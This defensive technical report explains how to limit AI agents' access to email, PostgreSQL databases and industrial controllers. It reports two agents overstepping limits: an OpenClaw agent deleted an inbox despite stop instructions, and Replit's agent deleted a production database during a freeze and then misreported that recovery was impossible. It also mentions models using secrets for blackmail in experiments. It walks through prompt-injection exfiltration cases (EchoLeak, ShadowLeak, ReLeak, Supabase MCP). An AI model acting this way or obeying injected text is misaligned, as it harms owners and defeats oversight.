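If the agent has to send some messages itself, the proxy can check recipients against a list of approved addresses. It should check the copy and blind-copy fields too. Approving only the company's own domain separates internal from external mail, which neither provider's permissions can do. Even then, an internal address may belong to a mailing list with outside members.

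Having a person release each draft is safer, provided that person can see everything that will go out, including recipients, attachments and the real destinations of links. The agent should not be able to change a draft after somebody has approved it. Mail.ReadWrite also lets an agent edit drafts written by people, who may then send the altered text without rereading it. Giving the agent a mailbox where nobody else writes drafts avoids this.

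### Why reading mail can open other accounts

Many online services treat control of a mailbox as proof of identity. When a user forgets a password, the service emails a reset link, and whoever opens the link can choose a new password. Other services email a one-time code at sign-in. An agent that can read the mailbox and use a web browser can request a reset, read the message and take over the account, even with a read-only mail token. Such an agent can therefore act in any account whose password can be reset through the mailbox.

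An attacker can also steal sign-in codes through an assistant. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists sign-in codes among the data an attacker could have taken, along with emails and meeting details. The victim had to click one link. It led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it, according to *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026). Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

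An agent's read access should exclude password resets and sign-in codes, but neither Gmail nor Graph has a permission that excludes them. Limiting the agent to headers is not enough, because some services put the code in the subject line, which both gmail.metadata and Mail.ReadBasic reveal. A proxy can withhold messages that look like resets or codes, though it will miss some.

Excluding messages by label can fail too. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Bypasses DLP Policies, Summarizes Confidential Emails Since January* (2026) reports that Copilot summarised sent and draft emails labelled confidential, although the organisations' rules excluded them.

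The most reliable solution is to give the agent a separate mailbox that nobody has used to register an account. If that is impractical, the owner can switch important accounts to an authenticator app or security key and remove email as a recovery method. Neither measure protects other sensitive mail, such as messages containing the kind of personal secrets that models have used for blackmail in experiments.

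### Sending and deleting

An owner cannot take back a message once it has reached another organisation's server. The "undo" button in a mail program works only because the program waits a few seconds before sending. An owner can hold an agent's outgoing mail for longer, such as an hour, so that staff have time to cancel a message, but this helps only if someone checks the queue.

Deletion can be undone if the mail system keeps a copy of the message. Google's gmail.modify scope lets an agent move messages to the trash but not delete them immediately and permanently. That requires the full-access scope, which Google tells developers to request only if they need to bypass the trash.

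Microsoft's description of Mail.ReadWrite makes no such distinction. An owner using Graph can keep backups that the agent cannot reach, or use a proxy that moves messages to a review folder instead of deleting them. Someone still has to notice a wrongful deletion before the system clears the trash or the backup expires.

### Data leaks from assistants that could only read

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a user's emails and files but could not send email by itself. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could still extract data through it by sending the user an email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

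Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how the data got out. The attacker's email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything.

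Microsoft had three protections against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. The classifier and the filter failed to recognise the forms the attack used. The browser rule failed because one of the approved addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request. Copilot had no tool for sending data, but the software that displayed its answers could send requests to the internet, so displaying an answer was in effect a write operation.

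Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its findings, and reported no known exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside mail separate from internal documents in the model's context and strictly limiting what the display can load. Limiting loading is more dependable because it does not require a model to recognise an attack, but it works only if no approved service forwards requests to other sites. They also report that Microsoft introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Using these options makes Copilot less useful when the excluded messages contain relevant information.

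A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from the provider's side, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might see no sign of the leak.

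On 3 December 2026, Simonovich reported three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything (*ReLeak*, 2026). The victim did not have to open the attacker's email, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the isolated environment for running code, but the block failed.

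Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. They say "too little progress has been made" since they exposed a similar flaw a year earlier (quoted in Faisal 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*).

Researchers found all these flaws, so the findings show that theft was possible but not how often it happens. They also suggest that blocking one route at a time does not reliably stop an assistant from leaking data. Customers cannot repair the vendor's software, but they can limit which mail and files the assistant searches. Where the product allows it, they can also exclude outside mail from sessions that handle confidential material.

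### The deleted inbox

An agent can also damage a mailbox without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in another inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway and kept going after she twice told it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer and shut it down.

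Reports differ on the damage. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

Yue said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction and kept working on the inbox.

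Afterwards the agent recorded the rule in a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the agent less likely to forget the rule, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. The successful trial did not reveal the problem because it used a smaller inbox. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require read access. With a read-only token, the mail server would have rejected every deletion, whatever the agent remembered and however large the inbox was. After approving the list, Yue could have given the agent permission to move those messages to the trash.

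### An agent for a supplier inbox

Suppose a manufacturer has a shared mailbox for its suppliers. An agent labels each message as an invoice, a delivery notice or a question, and prepares a reply for the purchasing staff to check and send. It needs the rights to:

- read messages in that mailbox;
- apply a label from a fixed list;
- save a draft reply.

It does not need to send or delete mail, edit received messages, change settings or read anyone else's mailbox.

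In Microsoft 365, Mail.ReadWrite restricted to that mailbox covers all three rights. It also allows deletion, so the company should keep backups or put a proxy between the agent and the mailbox. In Gmail, applying labels requires gmail.modify, which also allows sending. The company can instead give the agent a gmail.readonly token and have the agent pass labels and replies to a proxy that holds the gmail.modify token. The proxy accepts only requests to apply a listed label or save a draft.

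The company should also narrow what the agent can read at any one time. A supplier could send a message with a hidden instruction to include a competitor's prices in the reply. Allowing replies only to the original sender would not help, because the sender is the attacker. A proxy can prevent the disclosure by showing the agent only its correspondence with the supplier it is answering. The agent must also start with an empty context for each supplier, or it could carry over prices from the previous one.

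The table shows what could still go wrong at three levels of access. Full access here includes sending, deleting and changing settings.

| Access | Through a mistake | Through an injected instruction | If the agent pursues its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | It overlooks an urgent message or misreports a due date | It presents a fraudster's bank details as the supplier's, or leaks prices if it has any route to the internet | It hides messages that staff should see |
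| Read plus draft | It drafts a reply accepting the wrong price, and staff send it | It puts false payment details in a draft, and staff send it | It words drafts to steer staff towards a particular supplier |
| Full access | It confirms the wrong order or deletes unpaid invoices | It sends prices to a stranger or sets up a forwarding rule | It makes commitments in the company's name and deletes the evidence |

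With read-only or draft access, most of these harms can happen only if a staff member believes the agent or sends what it wrote. The main exception is a leak through a route to the internet. With full access, the agent can cause serious harm before anyone reviews its work.

Fraud involving bank details can succeed even when the agent has read-only access. If the agent accurately reports a new account number from a fraudulent email, an accountant may update the supplier's record and send the next payment to the fraudster. No mail permission prevents this, but the accountant can by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

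Giving an email agent access to payments would remove the opportunity for a person to check a payment before it is made. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. In their example, an attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains the agent's access rights and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity.

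## Access to databases

A database administrator can divide access rights much more finely than the owner of a mail account, who can separate only the rights the provider allows. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, can let an account read one column of one table and do nothing else. But agents often have much broader access, through a single tool that runs whatever the model writes in SQL, the language for reading and changing databases. A limit on the agent therefore has to hold for any SQL it might write.

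### Layers of read-only access

PostgreSQL calls an account a role. A new role has no rights to existing tables until an administrator grants them. These three commands create a role that can read a shop's orders:

```sql
CREATE ROLE report_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO report_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders TO report_agent;
```

The SELECT command reads rows. If the agent tries to insert, update or delete an order, PostgreSQL returns an error because the role lacks the privilege.

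A program can also open a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of commands that take effect together or not at all. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction blocks changes to rows in permanent tables, the database's structure and users' access rights. It allows writes to temporary tables, which disappear when the session ends.

A read replica is a server that continuously copies another server, the primary. PostgreSQL makes every connection to a replica "strictly read-only" and blocks writes even to temporary tables. A client cannot override this, according to The Build, a blog about PostgreSQL. A replica also keeps the agent's slow queries off the primary. However, its data arrives with a delay, so the agent may miss a customer's order placed a moment ago. The replica also copies the primary's roles and passwords, so the agent's role should have no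 write rights on the primary in case the agent can connect to it.

Views and row-level security limit what the agent can read. A view is a saved query that works like a table. An administrator can leave customers' addresses out of a view and let the agent read the view but not the table behind it. According to *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL*, a guide by the database consultancy CYBERTEC, this is safe only with the security_barrier option. Without it, PostgreSQL may run a function from the agent's query on hidden rows before it filters them out.

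Row-level security attaches the rule to the table itself. This policy limits the reporting agent to orders from one region:

```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY north_only ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO report_agent USING (region = 'north');
```

If no policy applies to a role, it can't read any rows. But superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute bypass every policy, and so does the table's owner by default, according to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*. The filter also gives no error when it hides rows, so an agent restricted to the northern region's rows that asks for total sales gets only that region's total and may report it as the total for the whole company.

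Some applications use one database role for all customers and store the current customer's ID in a session setting, which the policy checks. This is unsafe if an agent writes its own SQL, because the agent can change the setting. A policy that depends on the role, like the one above, avoids this problem.

| Layer | What it guarantees | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Role with only SELECT | The agent's own commands cannot change tables | Changes through functions that hold greater rights |
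| Read-only transaction | No command inside it changes permanent tables, even from a function | Ending the transaction and starting another |
| Read replica | No session on that server can change the data | Reading everything the role may read |
| Restricted view | The agent sees only the chosen rows and columns | Access to the full table, if the role also has rights there |
| Row-level security | The agent reads or changes only rows that the policy allows | Full access through an owner, superuser or BYPASSRLS role |

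### Why a read-only transaction is weaker than a read-only role

A read-only transaction gives little protection if the agent's SQL runs in the session that opened it. The SQL can include a command that ends the transaction, and later commands then run in a new one, which by default can write. An administrator can make a role's transactions read-only by default, but PostgreSQL lets the session override that setting, so it helps against accidental writes but not deliberate ones. A role without write rights avoids this problem, because a session cannot grant itself a right that its role lacks.

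Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) ran each agent query in a read-only transaction, which it then rolled back. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the software connecting the server to the database accepted several commands in one string. An agent could therefore end the transaction and write with all the rights of the server's role. The fix sends each query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one command, and closes the connection after each call.

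Closing the connection matters because the server reused connections. If one call shortened the time limit for queries, the next call on that connection had the same limit, even if it came from another user. A role with only SELECT permission would have blocked the unauthorised writes but not this kind of disruption. Datadog recommends a restricted role in any case.

A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and reported it, with a patch, in April 2025. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project, but the published package remained unpatched and still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August.

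Parameterised queries are the usual defence against SQL injection, but Datadog points out that they are hard to use when a tool is meant to run any query the agent writes. Some servers have instead tried to recognise writes from the text of the query. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a server that checked whether the text began with SELECT and so missed any commands after the first.

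A PostgreSQL server from AWS checked queries against a list of forbidden inputs. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list was incomplete and that a crafted query could change data. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a more serious failure of the same component, which could let an attacker run operating system commands on the database's host machine. Version 1.1.7 fixes both. AWS describes a role with minimal rights as the strongest control.

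### Queries that call functions with greater rights

A role with only SELECT permission can still change data by calling a function, which is code stored in the database. For example, `SELECT close_old_orders();` looks like a read, but the function may update thousands of rows.

Whether an agent can write to a database by calling a function depends on whose rights the function uses. PostgreSQL's *CREATE FUNCTION* provides two modes. With SECURITY INVOKER, the default, a function has only the caller's rights, so an agent that cannot write gains no write access by calling it. With SECURITY DEFINER, the function has its owner's rights. If the owner is an administrator, the agent can make any change that the function's code allows. Such a function can become a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler.

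By default, PostgreSQL allows every role to run a new function. CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* advises administrators to revoke that right for SECURITY DEFINER functions and grant it only to the users who need it. Before connecting an agent, an administrator should check which of these functions the agent's role can run. Connecting the agent only to a replica adds protection, because even a function with an administrator's rights cannot change data there. Such a function could still affect something outside the database, for example by calling a web service.

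The agent should not be able to create functions or triggers (code that runs automatically when data changes), because an administrator could later run its code by accident with full rights. PostgreSQL's *Function Security* describes this danger for human users and recommends tight control over who can define them.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers and provides an MCP server for them. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent using that server could expose private tables. Willison (2025) describes the scenario in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instruction. The agent follows it by reading a private table of access tokens for other services and adding the contents to the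 ticket, where the attacker can see them.

The database had row-level security, but the agent connected through a role that bypasses it. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that its server had not broken row-level security and that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Both points are compatible with the demonstration. PostgreSQL enforced its rules correctly, and those rules allowed the agent's role to read every row.

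A role that could read only the tickets table would have prevented the theft, because PostgreSQL would have rejected the query for the tokens. Read-only access to the whole database would have protected less, as in the GitHub case. The agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket, but it could still have leaked them through another tool.

The server now has a read-only mode, which runs queries as a read-only database user and disables the tools that make changes. Supabase recommends this mode, along with a setting that limits the server to one project. Without that limit, the agent can reach all the projects in the organisation.

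Supabase had also tried to make the model resist injected instructions. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands in them, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a working service. Developers can use a test database or anonymised records instead, but neither helps an agent that has to answer questions about real customers. Supabase acknowledges that many people who build apps by instructing an agent have no separate test database.

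### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, built an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's instructions. According to SaaStr, development and live use shared one database, which the agent could change directly. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version of his app had its own database.

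Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after some queries returned no results. A model generated that explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The freeze existed only as an instruction, and the database still accepted the agent's commands.

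The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. But Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Owners should know how to restore their data without relying on the agent's advice.

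Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze. At first, developers had to move database changes into production themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

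According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but not the production one, which it reads through a replica. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit prepares to apply any changes in the development database's structure, such as added or removed columns, to the production database. It flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. If a user removes an entire production database by mistake, Replit can restore it within seven days.

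Under this arrangement, the commands that Lemkin's agent ran would have deleted only development data. The agent can still affect production indirectly. It may remove a column in development, and the user may approve the same change in production without realising that it deletes live data. The agent also writes the code for the published app, which has permission to write to the production database, so a mistake in that code could delete customer records. The separation covers only databases that Replit manages, so it would not protect an outside database whose password the user had stored in the project.

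### When the agent has to write

Some agents are useful only if they can change live data. The owner can still limit how much each action changes and make sure the data can be recovered.

An administrator can give the agent a function to call instead of write access to a table. The function deliberately uses SECURITY DEFINER to run with its owner's rights. It makes one kind of change and rejects requests above a fixed number of rows or amount of money. It needs to be written carefully, because its checks are the only limit on what the agent can change through it.

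If a fixed function is too restrictive, a program can do a dry run. It opens a transaction, runs the agent's command, and checks how many rows changed before deciding whether to commit. For example, if the agent is supposed to correct one customer's address but doesn't specify which customer, the command might change 40,000 rows instead of one, and the program would cancel the transaction. The program must accept only one command at a time. Otherwise the agent could include a command that commits the change before the check, which is the same weakness as in the reference MCP server. Cancelling also can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email that a function has sent. If a person has to approve the change, testing it on a copy is usually better, because an open transaction can block other users from changing the same rows.

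Deletion can be made recoverable by marking a row as deleted and leaving it in the table. The application then ignores marked rows. PostgreSQL can limit the agent to changing only the column that holds the mark:

```sql
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (deleted_at)
  ON shop.customers TO support_agent;
```

This agent could hide every customer, which would disrupt the business, but it could not destroy their records. An administrator could restore them by clearing the column.

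Backups protect against damage that the other measures fail to prevent, provided the agent cannot delete or overwrite them. A database role usually has no access to backups on another system. A token for the cloud provider's account is more dangerous, because it may allow the agent to delete both the database and its backups. The owner should keep the backups under a separate account and practise restoring them, although restoring a backup loses any changes made after it was created.

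### A refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to give small refunds. The agent must read orders and record refunds, and a separate payment service sends the money to the card the customer paid with. The role below can read the orders table and call one function, but cannot change any table directly.

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA shop TO refund_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.orders TO refund_agent;

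CREATE FUNCTION shop.refund(order_no bigint, euros numeric)
RETURNS void LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = shop, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
  IF euros NOT BETWEEN 1 AND 100 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'amount outside limits';
  END IF;

  UPDATE refund_budget SET remaining = remaining - euros
    WHERE remaining >= euros;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'hourly budget spent';
  END IF;

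  UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + euros
    WHERE id = order_no AND refunded + euros <= total;
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'no such order, or refund too large';
  END IF;
END $$;

REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION shop.refund TO refund_agent;
```

The function first checks that the refund is between €1 and €100. It then subtracts the amount from a budget in a single-row table and adds the same amount to the order's refunds. If the order does not exist or the refunds would exceed its total, the function fails and PostgreSQL restores the budget. A scheduled job under a different role resets the budget to €1,000 every hour. The search_path line, which follows CYBERTEC's advice, prevents a caller from substituting a temporary table of the same name for the budget table.

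Suppose the shop has 200,000 orders averaging €60, none of them refunded. The table compares the most the agent could refund in an hour under three arrangements.

| Access | Calculation | Worst case per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The function above | Hourly budget | €1,000 |
| The same function without the hourly budget, at one call per second | 3,600 × €100 | €360,000 |
| UPDATE on the orders table | 200,000 × €60 | €12,000,000 |

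With general UPDATE rights, the agent could do this in a single command. The €12 million figure assumes that the agent doesn't change the order totals. The same right would also let it raise those totals and record larger refunds, so only the payment service or the shop's bank balance would limit the loss. The capped function reduces the worst case by a factor of 12,000.

The budget applies from one reset to the next, so an agent could refund €1,000 just before a reset and another €1,000 just after it. The most it could refund in any 60 minutes is therefore €2,000. Over a day it could refund €24,000, which may justify adding a daily budget.

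Most of the reduction from €360,000 to €1,000 comes from limiting the total as well as each call. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. It is easy here because every refund passes through one function in one database, but it is harder when an agent can also issue vouchers or cancel invoices through other services, each with its own limit.

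The function cannot determine whether a customer deserves a refund. An agent might misread the returns policy, or a customer might trick it into refunding €100 for goods that arrived in perfect condition. The shop could require a person to approve refunds above a smaller amount, but that would also delay refunds to honest customers.

The cap also does not limit what the agent reads. The agent can see all 200,000 orders, so an injected instruction could make it disclose other people's purchases. If the agent serves one customer at a time, the shop can replace the agent's SELECT right with a second function that returns an order only if the caller supplies both the order number and the email address on the order.

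## Access to industrial control systems

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and drive physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. A wrong command can destroy a machine or injure someone, which no backup can reverse. It is also harder to block than a wrong database command. PostgreSQL checks the role behind every query, but most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, guidance published in April 2026 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other parts of the US government. Without authentication, a controller generally carries out any valid command it receives, whoever sent it. OT equipment can stay in service for decades, so replacing such controllers takes a long time.

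An owner who wants an agent to read from a plant without commanding it therefore has to control which messages can reach the controllers.

### The levels of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, which runs from the sensors at level 0 to the office computers at levels 4 and 5. The uses of AI in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ACSC) and seven other agencies published in December 2025.

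| Level | What it contains | Typical uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None directly, but sensors supply data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small predictive models that detect local faults |
| 2 | Screens and software for supervising one process | Early warning of equipment problems |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian, a database of past measurements | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
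| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that analyse exported plant data |

Most AI systems at levels 0 to 3 are predictive models trained on measurements. Language models usually work at levels 4 and 5. An agent there can read a pump's temperature from a copy of the historian's records. A command from the same agent would have to pass through levels 3 and 2 to reach a controller, and the owner can block it at each boundary.

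### Reading and writing in Modbus

A firewall that blocks commands but allows readings has to tell them apart. This is fairly easy with Modbus, a common protocol for industrial devices, because every request contains a function code, a number that identifies the operation. Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus* explains that the simplest codes read or write single bits in a device's memory, while others handle 16-bit words. A bit might record whether a pump is on, and a word might hold a temperature. The table shows the common codes, most of them from Waveshare's *Modbus Protocol Specification*.

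| Code | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Read on/off values | Read |
| 3, 4 | Read numbers, such as measurements and settings | Read |
| 5, 15 | Switch one output, or several | Write |
| 6, 16 | Change one number, or several | Write |
| 23 | Read some numbers and change others | Both |

Code 23 combines a read and a write in one message. According to the manual for one Hitachi device, the device performs the write first and then returns the data from the read. A firewall that let the message through because it returns data would also let the write through. The operation is called "Read/Write Multiple Registers", so a filter that checked only whether the name began with "Read" would make the same mistake as the database server that checked whether a query began with SELECT.

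Manufacturers can also define their own function codes, and a firewall may not be able to tell whether these read or write, so allowing only codes known to read is safer than blocking those known to write. The firewall must sometimes check a subcode as well. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) assigns code 43 to reading a device's identification only in combination with subcode 14.

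Function codes do not distinguish harmless writes from dangerous ones. Code 6 can change the brightness of a display or the pressure limit of a boiler. CISA describes a finer method that sets read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. Where the equipment supports this, an owner could let an agent read every temperature value but write to only one.

Even read-only access can disrupt a control system. CISA warns that scanning a network to identify its devices may knock an old one offline. An agent that queries controllers directly could do this by accident, which is one reason to give it a copy of the data instead.

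### Letting data out without letting commands in

The usual way to provide a copy of plant data is for a server inside the OT network to regularly send measurements to an outside database, which the agent queries. The agent then needs no credential for the plant and no connection into it. If the agent's server instead logged in to the plant to fetch data, anyone who took over the agent could get in the same way.

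A firewall can require that every connection start inside the plant. But most network connections carry replies, so an attacker who controls the outside server can still send data back, and a flaw in the software that handles the replies might let the attacker in. A data diode is a hardware link that removes the return path, with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. No command can travel back through it, whatever the agent's abilities or credentials.

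The plant also receives no acknowledgements through a diode, so the sending server cannot confirm that a message arrived. Engineers can number the messages so that the receiver can detect gaps, or send important data more than once. The agent cannot request data beyond what engineers have set up the plant to send.

A data diode protects only its own link. If a supplier can log in remotely to maintain the equipment, an agent that finds the supplier's password may still reach the controllers. CISA notes that remote access is often meant only for monitoring or emergency changes, and that owners cannot enforce that limit without tools for managing privileged accounts. Removable drives can also carry files into a network that has no outside connection.

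A read-only firewall is less strict than a diode but more convenient, because the agent can send requests and receive answers. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes such firewalls in front of safety controllers. They pass readings but block commands and access to the manufacturer's programming service. To change the safety program, an engineer has to go to a workstation behind the firewall. Unlike a diode, the firewall relies on software, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it may get through.

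### The key switch and the Triton attack

Some controllers have a physical key that determines whether anyone can reprogram them. On a Triconex safety controller, made by Schneider Electric, the key positions include RUN, REMOTE and PROGRAM. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a report from the US government's response team for industrial systems, explains that nobody can program the controller while the key is in RUN or REMOTE. Rockwell Automation advises customers to turn the key to RUN so that its Allen-Bradley controllers reject changes to their built-in software, or firmware. These keys generally protect a controller's program but do not block ordinary commands, such as a new target temperature. An agent cannot turn the key, because someone has to be in the room to do it.

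In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers, which are separate from the ones that run the process, shut it down if, for example, the pressure becomes dangerous. The attackers moved from the office network through the OT network to the safety system, where they installed the Triton malware, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

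The key had been left in the PROGRAM position while the plant was running. Dragos states that in run mode, the controller would not have permitted arbitrary changes to its logic. Bugs in the attackers' malware stopped the attack by causing several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then found the intruders.

ICS-CERT points out that disabling a safety controller does not by itself disrupt a process that is running normally. The danger comes when the process also goes wrong and nothing shuts it down. A plant could therefore run for some time without its staff noticing that they had lost this protection.

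Leaving the key in RUN permanently is rarely possible, because engineers sometimes have to update the safety program. The plant therefore needs a way to notice when somebody forgets to turn the key back. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever the key is in PROGRAM, regular audits of the keys, and a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. No AI agent took part in the Triton attack, but an owner who temporarily allows an agent to change a controller can make the same mistake if the permission has no end date and someone must remember to revoke it.

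### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners recommend push-based or brokered transfer, in which data leaves the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI system persistent access to it, so that the system doesn't become a permanent route into the plant for attackers. For data that must reach a business network, they advise one-way transfer through an intermediate store whose traffic the owner can audit.

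The agencies' main example is predictive maintenance. A fictional organisation wants 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. The model has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service, and people decide what to do. The risk they name is that staff may replace a part too early. A missed failure would cost more, but it would have happened without the model too, unless staff had come to rely on the model and stopped their own inspections.

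An AI system with read-only access still needs supervision. In the same example, a separate statistical check looks for unusual predictions, staff monitor the model's performance on their normal control screens, and the system logs every input and output. The agencies also want the logs to identify each AI system separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a change.

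The guidance does not prohibit AI from controlling equipment, but it advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

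The agencies are stricter about safety decisions. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Such models make up information and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm, so the advice would keep a language model out of the kind of system that Triton attacked.

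### Agents in working plants

Some companies already give agents more than an advisory role. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition, a control system platform that makes recommendations and automated decisions. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations.

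Other products leave more to the staff. In September 2026, ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched a set of four agents that detect problems in chemical and energy plants and help workers resolve them (Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*). On 1 December, Emerson announced that it was adding agentic features to its chemical process software (Cassels, 2026, *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*). Both descriptions come from the vendors, so they are better evidence of what companies want to sell than of how safely the agents work.

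### An agent that proposes a temperature

An agent can influence a process without commanding it directly if a conventional controller checks each of its proposals. Suppose a plant keeps a liquid product in a heated tank at 80 °C. This target is the setpoint, and a controller opens and closes a steam valve to maintain it. The agent reads the plant's data and may propose a new setpoint *s′* to replace the current one, *s*. The controller accepts the proposal only if all of these conditions hold:

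- Range: 75 °C ≤ *s′* ≤ 85 °C.
- Rate of change: |*s′* − *s*| ≤ 1 °C, and at least 10 minutes have passed since the last change.
- Interlocks: the circulation pump is running and the tank is at least half full.

An interlock is a fixed rule that prevents an action under certain conditions. Here it prevents the agent from adjusting the heating when the liquid is not circulating or the tank is nearly empty. The table shows how the controller would treat five proposals.

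| Current setpoint | Proposal | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 120 °C | Normal | Rejected: out of range |
| 80 °C | 84 °C | Normal | Rejected: step too large |
| 80 °C | 81 °C | Pump stopped | Rejected: interlock |
| 80 °C | 81 °C | Normal | Accepted |
| 81 °C | 82 °C | Four minutes after the last change | Rejected: too soon |

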